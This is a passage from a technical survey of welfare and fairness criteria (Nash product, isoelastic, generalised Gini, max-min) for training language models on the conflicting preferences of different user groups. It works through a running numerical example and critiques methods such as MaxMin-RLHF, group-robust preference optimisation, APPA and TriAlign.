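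The gradient rule also implies a guarantee for each user. With weights of 1/Jᵢ*, no policy can make the sum of Jᵢ/Jᵢ* over n users exceed n, so if returns are never negative, no policy can give any user more than n times what the Nash policy gives them. Mandal and Gan state this for the max-min policy, but it holds for every policy, including the one that is best for that user. With population shares as exponents, each group is guaranteed a fraction of its best return equal to its share. The second group must therefore get at least 2 out of 10, and it gets 4.

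The objection is that the product's choice depends on where each user's reward scale puts zero. If the first user's rewards were 110, 107 and 100 instead of 10, 7 and 0, the head-count product would select C, although the user's preferences would be the same. A developer could instead multiply the users' gains over a reference policy. If that policy gives each response a third of the time, the head-count product of the gains selects B.

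### The family between the sum and the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, which averages the returns after raising them to a power p:

W = (s₁·J₁^p + s₂·J₂^p)^(1/p)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the population shares, and the implied weights are proportional to sᵢ·Jᵢ^(p − 1). Economists call the family isoelastic because a 1% rise in a user's return always lowers that user's relative weight by about (1 − p)%. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, described earlier, used the same kind of formula to decide whom to ask.

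At p = 1, the formula is the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the Nash product, and as p approaches negative infinity, it becomes the minimum. The table shows the results with 80% and 20%.

| p | First group's return | Second group's return | Implied weight on the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 7 | 6 | 0.61 |
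| −∞ | 6.36 | 6.36 | 0.36 |

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these functions satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle for every p below 1. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which applies a weighted version to RLHF, treats p as the degree of fairness. The family is appealing because one number expresses how much inequality matters, but there is no obvious way to choose it.

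Kim, Moondra and colleagues (*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, 2025) warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. If the system in the running example had to give the same response every time, lowering p from 0.59 to 0.57 would switch it from A to B and raise the second group's return from 0 to 6. They propose giving decision-makers a small portfolio of policies, chosen so that for every p at least one achieves a set fraction of the best possible score. Three policies were enough for a health programme when that fraction was 60%. In the running example, B alone achieves at least 85% for every p, which is a good reason to choose it if people can't agree on p.

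A dislike of inequality can also affect how many questions a system should ask before it answers. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an assistant that can ask users about some features of an answer and must guess the rest. A user's utility is the number of features minus the number of questions asked and the number of wrong guesses. Suppose there are ten features, and 80% of users belong to one cluster and 20% to another with opposite tastes. Each user departs from their cluster's taste on 10% of features.

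If the assistant guesses the majority's tastes without asking, majority users get 9 and minority users get 1. If it asks one question to infer the cluster, both groups get 7.38 on average. The head-count average is slightly higher without the question, at 7.40, but asking already scores higher at p = 0.9.

### Weights by rank

A generalised Gini welfare function sorts users from worst off to best off and gives larger weights to lower ranks:

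W = ω₁·J₍₁₎ + ω₂·J₍₂₎ + … + ωₙ·J₍ₙ₎, with ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ … ≥ ωₙ

where J₍₁₎ is the lowest return. The implied weights are the rank weights, assigned to whoever ends up at each rank. If several users tie, they share their weights in proportions that depend on the frontier.

The 80/20 population can be treated as five people, four with the first user's rewards and one with the second's. If the worst-off person's weight is 0.4, A scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6, so B wins. If the weight is below 1/3, A wins. If it is above 7/11, the result is the same as max-min. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that, in general, the function approaches max-min as the other weights shrink to zero, and leximin as the weights become more and more unequal.

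Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the generalised Gini score equals the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to users. With weights of 2 and 1, for instance, returns of 3 and 1 give a weighted sum of 7 or 5 depending on the assignment, so the score is 5. They conclude that the fairest policy always maximises some weighted sum. This holds only if policies can randomise. Without randomisation, the fairest policy under strongly unequal rank weights may not maximise any weighted sum, as with the earlier compromise worth 4 to each user.

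Rank weights let a developer state directly how much priority the worst-off people get. But the weights depend only on the order of people's returns, so a person whose return is 0.01 below the next person's gets the same extra weight as a person whose return is 5 below.

### Limits on the gap between groups

A developer can also maximise the head-count sum while limiting the gap between the groups' returns:

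maximise s₁J₁ + s₂J₂, subject to J₁ − J₂ ≤ g

In the running example, limiting the gap to 4 gives returns of 8 and 4, the same as the head-count Nash product. The implied weights are s₁ − λ and s₂ + λ, where λ is the amount welfare would rise if the developer loosened the limit by one unit. Here λ is about 0.13, so the weights are again 2/3 and 1/3. A gap limit is attractive because anyone can understand it and check whether a policy meets it.

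But a policy can meet the limit by making some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a prompt has two responses. Response A is worth 9 to the first group and 5 to the second, and response B is worth 5 to both. With a limit of 2, the policy must give response B half the time. The first group's return falls from 9 to 7, and the second group's stays at 5. Now λ is 0.8, so the first group's weight is 0. If response B were worth 4.9 to both groups, the first group's weight would be slightly negative, and the limit would leave both groups worse off.

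Minimising an index of inequality has the same fault. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that policies with the lowest Gini index need not be Pareto optimal, because the index measures inequality relative to total reward. Returns of 5 and 5 have a Gini index of 0, and returns of 7 and 6 have an index of 0.04, so minimising the index selects 5 and 5 even though both users prefer 7 and 6.

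The table compares the criteria on the 80/20 population. Anonymity can apply to people or to groups. The last column shows whether changing the unit of one user's rewards can change the policy.

| Criterion | Returns | Implied weights | Always Pareto optimal? | Anonymous between | Depends on units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum by head count | 10 and 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | Yes | People | Yes |
| Equal weight per group | 7 and 6 | 0.50, 0.50 | Yes | Groups | Yes |
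| Max-min | 6.36 each | 0.36, 0.64 | Not when there are ties | Both | Yes |
| Leximin | 6.36 each | 0.36, 0.64 | Yes | Whichever it ranks | Yes |
| Nash product by head count | 8 and 4 | 0.67, 0.33 | If everyone can get more than 0 | People | No |
| Isoelastic by head count, p = −1 | 7.4 and 5.2 | 0.67, 0.33 | If everyone can get more than 0 | People | Yes |
| Generalised Gini, 0.4 on the worst-off fifth | 7 and 6 | 0.60, 0.40 | If all rank weights are positive | People | Yes |
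| Head count with a gap of at most 4 | 8 and 4 | 0.67, 0.33 | No | Neither | Yes |

### Who draws the groups

Most of these criteria give different results if the developer groups people differently. Suppose the developer splits the larger group into four regional groups of 20% each, all with the same rewards. Equal weight per group now puts 0.8 on those rewards, so the policy switches from B to A even though what people want hasn't changed.

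Splitting a group can change the max-min policy only if its members have different rewards. The second group's rewards of 0, 6 and 10 might be the average of two halves, one with rewards of 0, 2 and 10 and the other with 0, 10 and 10. Under the earlier max-min policy, the first half gets only 2.7. If the developer treats the halves as separate groups, the max-min policy gives A half the time and C the other half, so everyone gets 5 on average. The half that liked B loses 5, and the majority loses 1.4.

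The way people are divided into groups doesn't affect the head-count sum, because it always adds up the same people's rewards. For the other criteria, the division is part of the definition of fairness. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this by treating who the parties are, how much weight each gets and which preferences are admissible as decisions made outside their method. Treating each person as a group would avoid drawing boundaries, but few people supply enough comparisons for a developer to estimate their rewards well.

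### Fair chances or fair outcomes

A coin toss between A and C gives each user 5 on average, but one of them gets nothing each time. Whether this is fair depends on when the developer applies the welfare function. If G is the list of rewards that users actually get in one run, the developer can maximise either

W(E[G]), the welfare of expected returns, or E[W(G)], the expected welfare of actual results

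When W is the minimum, the coin toss scores 5 by the first formula and 0 by the second. Both formulas give the same score when W is a sum, because the average of sums is the sum of the averages. All the results in the table use expected returns, so the max-min mixture of B and C is fair only in expectation. The first user still gets 0 in one of every eleven answers on average. Maximising the expected minimum selects B every time.

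Judging an allocation by people's chances can give almost the opposite verdict from judging it by their actual results. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which nobody envies anyone else's chances, but the probability that nobody envies anyone's actual result is only about 1%. Another allocation in the same example is unfair in chances but has a 99% probability of a result that leaves nobody envious.

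Judging fairness by outcomes can also select a policy that is off the frontier. In the earlier example with only A, C and a compromise worth 4 to each user, maximising the expected minimum selects the compromise, although the coin toss dominates it in expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the welfare of expected returns and criticises earlier work for maximising expected welfare. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) recounts an opposing argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that people's agreement matters only after the uncertainty is resolved.

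Kim and colleagues suggest using expected returns when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate, and expected welfare when a single run matters most. By this test, expected returns are a reasonable standard for an assistant's tone, since a regular user sees hundreds of answers, but a poor one for a decision that a person faces once. The test is harder to apply to groups. If an assistant tosses a separate coin for each of a million people, both groups' average rewards will be very close to 5, but about half of the people in each group will get nothing.

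A policy that aims for fair outcomes over a long task has to take into account what each user has already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, the first user has already received 10 and the second nothing. One action would give the second user 10, and another would give both users 5. The rank weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off user. If only future rewards count, giving both users 5 scores higher, by 5 to 2. If past rewards count too, giving the second user 10 scores higher, by 10 to 7.

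### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

With equal weights, A and C are equally good, so Harsanyi's axioms imply that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes Harsanyi's 1975 reply that people acting for society must follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen answered that higher standards need not include the independence axiom, which forces the coin toss to be no better. The 2023 paper adds that Harsanyi's assumptions prevent society from being more cautious about risk than its members are, which does not seem like a higher standard.

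Another reply is to keep the axioms and count fairness as part of the outcome, so that winning a coin toss and receiving a favour are different outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, leave open whether to do this or to give up the axiom. They suggest that people value chances in themselves, and that an even chance of something can be worth more than half as much as having it for certain. If an even chance of 10 were worth 6 to each user, the coin toss would total 12, while A or C would still total 10.

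Critics also argue that a planner who prefers the coin toss will be inconsistent. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the winner still favours one person, so the planner should want another toss. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this assumes choices should depend only on what can still happen. A planner who cares about chances can reasonably consider that the loser has already had a chance. This is a good answer if the system keeps a record of past tosses, but an assistant that treats each conversation separately may not keep one.

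Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, combine people's choices instead of their preferences. Their main condition is that if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too. They extend this condition to other unanimous statements about choice probabilities. Society's choice probabilities are then a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. This allows society to toss a coin and avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences. But if each user in the running example always chose their favourite response, society would choose A or C and never B, which both users prefer to the coin toss. Diamond's objection matters most when there is no good compromise like B.

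### Ranking policies without comparing utilities

Most of these welfare functions need a common unit for users' rewards, and the Nash product needs a zero point. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids both requirements by using only each user's ranking of policies. A user's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that the user likes less, measured as a volume in the polytope of occupancy measures. Multiplying a user's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the score.

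In the running example, the possible policies form a triangle of probabilities for A, B and C. The first user prefers B to 70% of these policies, and the second user prefers it to 60%. Alamdari and colleagues' max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest of these percentages. The resulting policy chooses B about 95% of the time and C about 5%, for returns of 6.67 and 6.19. Each user prefers this policy to about 64% of the alternatives.

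Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every user a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many users there are. Their proof uses the fact that any flat cut through the polytope's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every user likes the policy at that point at least as much as 1/e of all policies. No higher guarantee is possible in general. When each user wants a different action and values the rest at 0, the highest score that a policy can guarantee every user approaches 1/e as the number of users grows.

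Group sizes also matter in the proportional veto core, another of their criteria, which lets a group that makes up x% of the population veto the x% of policies it likes least. In the 80/20 population, the smaller group can veto any policy that gives it less than 3.46, and the larger group can veto any that gives it less than 7.55. The Pareto optimal policies that neither group can veto are mixtures of A and B, ranging from returns of 8.27 for the larger group and 3.46 for the smaller to returns of 7.55 and 4.90. They include the head-count Nash policy, with returns of 8 and 4.

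They also adapt voting rules. A volume version of the Borda count adds up the users' scores. It selects B with equal weights but A with weights set by head count, so rankings alone don't protect a minority. Plurality, which maximises the number of users who get their favourite policy, is computationally hard even to approximate.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Agents cared about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties for incidents by a random factor. They then rescaled each agent's return to run from 0 to 1. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where lower is better, and overall welfare with the geometric mean, where higher is better.

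| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Geometric mean, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The comparison shows how badly the sum and leximin can do when rewards are on different scales. It doesn't show that they are worse definitions of fairness, because the researchers rescaled the returns only after choosing the policies. Leximin might have done much better if the returns had been rescaled from the start.

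Measuring policies by volume has its own weakness, because the result depends on how many versions of each response exist. Suppose the system in the running example can also give a reworded version of C that each user values as much as C. The users' preferences and the attainable returns stay the same, but policies that favour C now fill more of the space, so the first user prefers B to 91% of policies and the second user prefers it to only 36%. Under the max-quantile rule, the system now chooses C or its rewording 31% of the time, and the users' returns become about 4.8 and 7.2.

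A language model can phrase almost any answer in a huge number of ways, so a developer would first have to decide which answers count as the same. Current algorithms are also far from handling that many answers. Alamdari and colleagues say that their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of agents, states and actions.

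## Training for the worst-off group and other fairness goals

Under max-min, the best policy in the running example gives both users 6.36 and corresponds to weights of 4/11 and 7/11. A developer doesn't know these weights in advance, so most max-min training algorithms find them along with the policy. They alternate between improving the policy and raising the weight of whichever group is doing worst.

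### A game between the policy and the weights

The lower of two returns is also the lowest weighted sum that any weights can produce:

min(J₁, J₂) = min over w of [w·J₁ + (1 − w)·J₂]

For example, B gives returns of 7 and 6, so its weighted sum is lowest, at 6, when all the weight is on the second user. Maximising the lowest return is therefore a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy to maximise the weighted sum and an opponent chooses w to minimise it.

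By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the outcome is the same whichever player chooses first. If the opponent chooses w first, the policy's best weighted sum is the largest of 10w, 6 + w and 10(1 − w). This is 10 when w is 0, falls to 6.36 when w is 4/11, and rises again to 10 when w is 1. The opponent's best choice is therefore w = 4/11, which makes the max-min return 6.36.

A simple way to solve the game is to play it many times. In each round, the developer trains the best policy for the current weights, then multiplies each user's weight by e^(−η·Jᵢ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update with step size η. Users with lower returns gain weight relative to users with higher returns. With η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, the running example goes as follows.

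| Rounds | Response | Returns | Second user's weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | B | 7 and 6 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| 7 | C | 0 and 10 | 0.65 → 0.40 |
| 8 to 17 | B | 7 and 6 | 0.40 → 0.65 |
| 18 | C | 0 and 10 | 0.65 → 0.40 |

The policy chooses B until the second user's weight passes 7/11, or about 0.64. It then chooses C once, which gives the first user nothing and shifts weight back to that user. From round 8 onwards, each cycle has ten rounds of B and one of C, the same proportions as in the max-min mixture. Over the first 100 rounds, the users' average returns are 6.37 and 6.36.

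This works in general. Let v be the max-min return. In every round, the policy's weighted sum is at least v, because the policy is the best one for those weights and the max-min policy would already score v or more. A standard result about the multiplicative update limits how far the average weighted sum can exceed the worst-off user's average return. With n users, T rounds and returns that span a range R, it follows that

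worst-off user's average return ≥ v − log(n)/(ηT) − η·R²/8

A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both losses shrink in proportion to 1/√T. If the step is too large, the average can be wrong no matter how long training lasts. With η = 0.5, the weights in the running example soon swing so far that the policy alternates between C and A. Each user then gets an average reward of 5, which is less than either would get from the max-min mixture.

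### The last policy can differ from the average

The guarantee covers the average of all the policies, but the last policy in the running example is always B or C. If training stops after a round of C, the first user gets nothing. To use the average, a developer would have to save many policies and choose one at random for each conversation, which is expensive with large language models.

*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) recounts a proof that several versions of the multiplicative weights update don't converge to a single solution. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proves that an optimistic version converges to the solution when both players use it and the solution is unique. This version counts the latest returns twice and subtracts the previous ones, which amounts to predicting that the next round will resemble the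 last. The theorem covers games with a fixed table of payoffs, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for neural networks.

The KL penalty also helps because it makes the best score for given weights β·log Z, as shown earlier, which is a smooth convex function of w. Its slope is J₁ − J₂ under the best policy for those weights. Lowering w when the first user is better off therefore reduces this score, and small enough steps lead to its minimum. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the minimum is at w = 0.48. The policy at that weight chooses A 13% of the time, B 68% and C 19%, and both users get about 6.0. Each gets about 0.3 less than with the mixture of B and C, but the developer needs only one policy.

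### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper applying max-min to language models. It begins with a lower bound on the error of a single pooled reward. Suppose a population has two groups, one of which makes up a share s. The pooled probability of preferring one response over another then differs from that group's own probability by (1 − s) times the disagreement between the groups. In the 80/20 population, 99.9% of the first group and 2% of the second choose B over C. The pooled figure is about 80%, which is 20 points from the first group's figure and 78 from the second's.

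Similar rewards predict similar choices, so a large error in the choice probabilities implies a large error in the reward. If D is the largest length of a response's feature vector, the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

ε·(1 − s) / (4D)

With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choices. With more groups, it measures how much farther the group is from a chosen comparison group than the next most distant group is. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the group's loss of return grows at least with the square of the error in the reward.

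They call this an impossibility result, but it compares the pooled policy with the best policy for the group. No shared policy can match that for every group when the groups' preferences conflict. The bound does explain why the smaller of two groups usually gets the less accurate reward.

The method has two stages. The first learns a reward for each group without knowing who belongs to which, by a form of expectation-maximisation:

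1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each person to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
3. Refit each model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

In the second stage, the developer trains the policy. Each step estimates every group's average reward and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much one step can change the policy. Each step gives the worst-off group a weight of 1 and the others 0, but the small steps keep the policy from jumping between extremes.

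This rule requires the groups' rewards to have the same zero point, which can't be determined from comparisons. If the second user's learned rewards were 5, 11 and 15 instead of 0, 6 and 10, the max-min policy would choose A 44% of the time and B 56%. Both users would appear to get 8.3, but the second would get only 3.3 on the original scale.

#### Results with simulated users

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two groups. The majority (80%) wanted positive reviews, and the rest wanted short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The groups' wishes didn't conflict much, because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

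The larger experiments used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The training data for each experiment came from 60 simulated users in two groups, and the clustering method assigned all of them to the correct group after four iterations. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups to test the pooled reward.

| Ratio of users | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
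|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy occurs by 2:1, when the pooled reward already predicts the smaller group's choices slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the policies' answers to the original model's. The table shows the win rates for the group that was smaller in the unequal data.

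| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The difference between 60% and 45% overstates the effect of max-min training. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering equal numbers of users from each group, so the pooled reward with a 1:1 ratio is the closer comparison. Its win rates are 8, 2 and 3 points lower than max-min's. The tests used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 was both annotator and judge. The larger group did no worse under max-min than under pooling at 10:1. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that these groups' wishes conflicted less than those of the two users in the running example.

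### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, play the same game without separate reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation, which uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective in reverse: a response's reward equals β·log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt, so a policy's probabilities reveal an implied reward. For a person who chose response y over z, the loss is

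−log σ(β·[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(z)/π₀(z))])

The loss is 0.69 if the implied reward predicts a 50% chance of that choice, and 0.05 if it predicts 95%. The constant cancels out, so the loss doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero points that affect MaxMin-RLHF.

Instead of averaging the loss over everyone, Ramesh and colleagues minimise the largest average loss of any group. Each training step has four parts:

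1. Draw a group g with probability N_g/N, its share of the comparisons, and then draw one of its comparisons.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss · N/N_g).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Move the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight times N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. A group with a tenth of the data is sampled only a tenth of the time, so the factor multiplies the weight of each of its comparisons by ten. Because the weights depend on accumulated losses, one unusual comparison rarely changes which group has priority.

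Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error of the policy averaged over T training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is convex, as it is when training adjusts only a model's last layer. But their algorithm returns the policy from the final step, which the proof doesn't cover.

#### Results on global opinion data

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The researchers chose Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, which had between 309 and 712 questions each. For each question, they treated the country's most common answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. They trained Gemma-2B with a variant of the loss that reduces overfitting by aiming for a fixed gap in implied reward between the two responses.

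Across five runs, the robust method on average lowered the worst country's loss and raised the worst country's accuracy compared with ordinary training. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The algorithm gave more weight to two countries on which the model had been least accurate before preference training. Simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons helped explain the gain. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size did nearly as well. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

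In these experiments, the prompt includes the country, so the model is a group-conditioned policy that can give Nigerians one answer and Japanese people another. The countries compete for training steps and for the network's limited capacity, but they don't have to share an answer. With enough data and capacity, the model could serve every country well whatever the weights. Consistent with this, Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage from training for the worst-off group when groups have equal amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

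If the policy didn't take the group as an input, minimising the worst group's loss would be a poor substitute for maximising the lowest return. Suppose the two users in the running example compare each pair of responses equally often. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the single policy that minimises the larger loss chooses B only 35% of the time and gives the users returns of 5.7 and 5.3. Max-min training with the same penalty produces a policy that chooses B 68% of the time and gives both users 6.0. The results differ because the loss measures how well the policy predicts users' choices, and a single policy best predicts two opposite sets of choices by being nearly indifferent.

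### Projection optimisation for other fairness criteria

A developer may prefer a criterion between the sum and the minimum, such as an isoelastic welfare function with p = 0.5. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh turn any criterion from this family into a series of weighted sums. The developer first sets a target level of welfare, c. The lists of returns that reach this level form a convex target set, and the aim is to bring the policy's returns, each minus the KL penalty, as close to this set as possible. In each round, the developer

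- averages the returns of all the policies so far,
- finds the nearest point in the target set, and
- trains a policy with weights proportional to each user's shortfall from that point.

For max-min in the running example without a KL penalty, suppose the target return is at least 7 for both users. Starting with equal weights gives policy B, with returns of 7 and 6. Only the second user is below the target, so that user gets all the weight and the next policy is C. The returns now average 3.5 and 8, so the first user gets all the weight and the third policy is A. The averages become 5.7 and 5.3, and over many more rounds they approach 6.57 and 6.25.

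The lowest return, 6.25, is slightly below the max-min value of 6.36 because the target of 7 for both returns is unattainable, and the attainable point closest to it isn't quite the fairest one. Xiong and Singh prove that the shortfall is at most √m + 1 times the error in the target, where m is the number of returns. Here the bound is 1.5, but the actual shortfall is only 0.11. A target of 6.5 would raise the lowest return to 6.34. With a target of 6, the method could stop at B, which already meets it. The developer therefore has to guess roughly what is attainable or try several targets.

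The method can also serve groups with different criteria by aiming for the set of returns that satisfy every group's target. If no policy can reach that set, it looks for the policy whose returns are closest to the set.

In practice, the researchers avoid retraining in every round by training one model per objective and combining the models with Shi and colleagues' decoding-time method. They also average the weights over the rounds instead of the policies, which leaves a single policy at the end. In their experiments, they ran seven rounds with Llama 2 7B and estimated the returns from 100 sampled prompts. For max-min, they compared the results with MaxMin-RLHF.

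| Objectives | Projection optimisation | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and humour | 1.10 and 1.30 | 1.53 and 1.15 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.03 and 0.50 | −0.14 and 0.39 |

Each method has the higher minimum on one pair, although the paper describes its own results as better. In tests with two groups that used different criteria, projection optimisation came closer to the targets in seven of ten comparisons. Its clearest advantage is that a developer can change the criterion without training new models. However, these experiments balanced qualities of an answer, and the groups agreed on how to score each quality.

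### Adjusting the weights gradually

Giving all the weight to one group at each step discards what the other groups' rewards could teach the policy. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep every group's weight above zero. Their setting is federated: each group keeps its preference data on its own computers, scores the policy's responses there, and sends back only the scores. The central system updates a running record of each group's average reward,

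new record = 0.8 × old record + 0.2 × latest average

and gives each group a weight proportional to e^((1 − record)/0.1). If two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

The system multiplies each reward by its group's weight, exponentiates the results, averages them and takes the logarithm of the average. If the two groups' current rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, a small improvement for the worse-off group counts almost four times as much as the same improvement for the other. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of around 10% of the mean or less, the system switches to a plain average.

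Srewa and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to forecast survey answers, using GlobalOpinionQA and a survey of American demographic groups. The policy's input didn't include the group, so it had to make the same forecast for every group. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's scores for ranking the possible answers, where 1 is a perfect match with a group's ranking.

| Training | Countries: average | Countries: worst | US groups: average | US groups: worst |
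|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.461 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.255 |
| Average reward | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.518 | 0.309 |
| Lowest reward | 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.315 |

The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group, matches the rise from 0.359 to 0.461. But training on the average reward had lowered the worst country's score below the original model's, and APPA improved on the original by only 6%. For the American groups, the three training methods gave nearly the same worst score. Training on the lowest reward gave slightly higher worst scores than APPA with the other two models on that task. It also gave the smallest model a higher average than APPA did, 0.823 compared with 0.780, when the task was to forecast the percentage choosing each answer.

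The rewards came from a model that predicted each group's answers, because many countries hadn't answered every question. The results therefore measure how well the policy matched those predictions, not whether people in each group would prefer the policy's answers.

### A Nash-inspired objective

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, address a different kind of unfairness. A personalised model may adapt its style to the user, but the accuracy of its answers shouldn't depend on whether the user is, say, male or upper class. Their objective adds a logarithm to each group's return:

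maximise Σ (Rᵢ + λ·log(Rᵢ + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the Nash product, so this criterion lies between the sum and the product. By the gradient rule for welfare functions, each group's weight is proportional to 1 + λ/(Rᵢ + ε). With λ = 1 and a negligible ε, a group with a return of 0.5 has a weight of 3, and a group with 0.8 has 2.25.

Another term penalises each group for the distance between its accuracy and the average over all groups. This has the same weakness as a limit on the gap between groups. Suppose only one of eight groups gets a correct answer, worth 1. The average is then 1/8, so that group's penalty is 7/8 times the strength of the term. If the strength is above 8/7, the group scores higher by getting a wrong answer like the rest.

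To create training data, eight copies of a model answer the same question for users from different social groups. The copies receive feedback on how their answers differ and can revise them for up to four turns. The final model learns to imitate these answers, giving more weight to those that earned higher returns.

The logarithm contributes a factor of (Q + ε)^(λ/β) to this imitation weight, where Q is the answer's expected return. If the exponent is 1 and ε is negligible, raising the return from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the factor, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. Training therefore distinguishes more sharply between better and worse answers where returns are low. But an answer with a return of 0.1 also has only an eighth of the influence of one with a return of 0.8, so the method doesn't simply prioritize groups that are doing badly.

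Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and removed each part of the objective in turn. The table shows accuracy on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, when the prompt specified the user's preferred style.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Without the Nash term | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Without the consistency penalty | 73.9% | 68.4% |
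| Full method | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Both parts raised average accuracy as well as the worst group's. That is plausible here because a correct answer is correct for everyone, so helping one group doesn't require hurting another. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the benefits were less even. Writing an answer without user information and then adapting its style averaged 76.9%, with 75.5% for the worst group. The full method raised the average to 83.1% but the worst group's accuracy only to 75.7%, so nearly all of the gain went to groups that were already better off.

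The users were synthetic, and GPT-4o created the style preferences and judged whether answers met them. Since the trained model also receives the user's profile, the experiment doesn't test a shared policy for people who want different answers.

### Noisy groups and falling average quality

A group can have a high loss because its members answer inconsistently, and more training can't fix that. If one group's choices are as random as coin tosses, no policy can predict them with an average loss below 0.69. If another group makes the same choice 95% of the time, its loss can fall to about 0.20. Under the multiplicative update with η = 0.01, the noisy group's weight would grow to about 140 times the other's within 1,000 steps. The consistent group would have almost no influence, even though only it could still benefit from better predictions.

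A developer can detect this by recording each group's weight and loss during training. A weight that keeps growing while the group's loss stays flat suggests noise, or a group the model can't serve better. One remedy is to subtract the lowest loss each group could attain, which the developer can estimate by training a model for that group alone. APPA's switch to a plain average doesn't help here, because the groups' rewards stay far apart.

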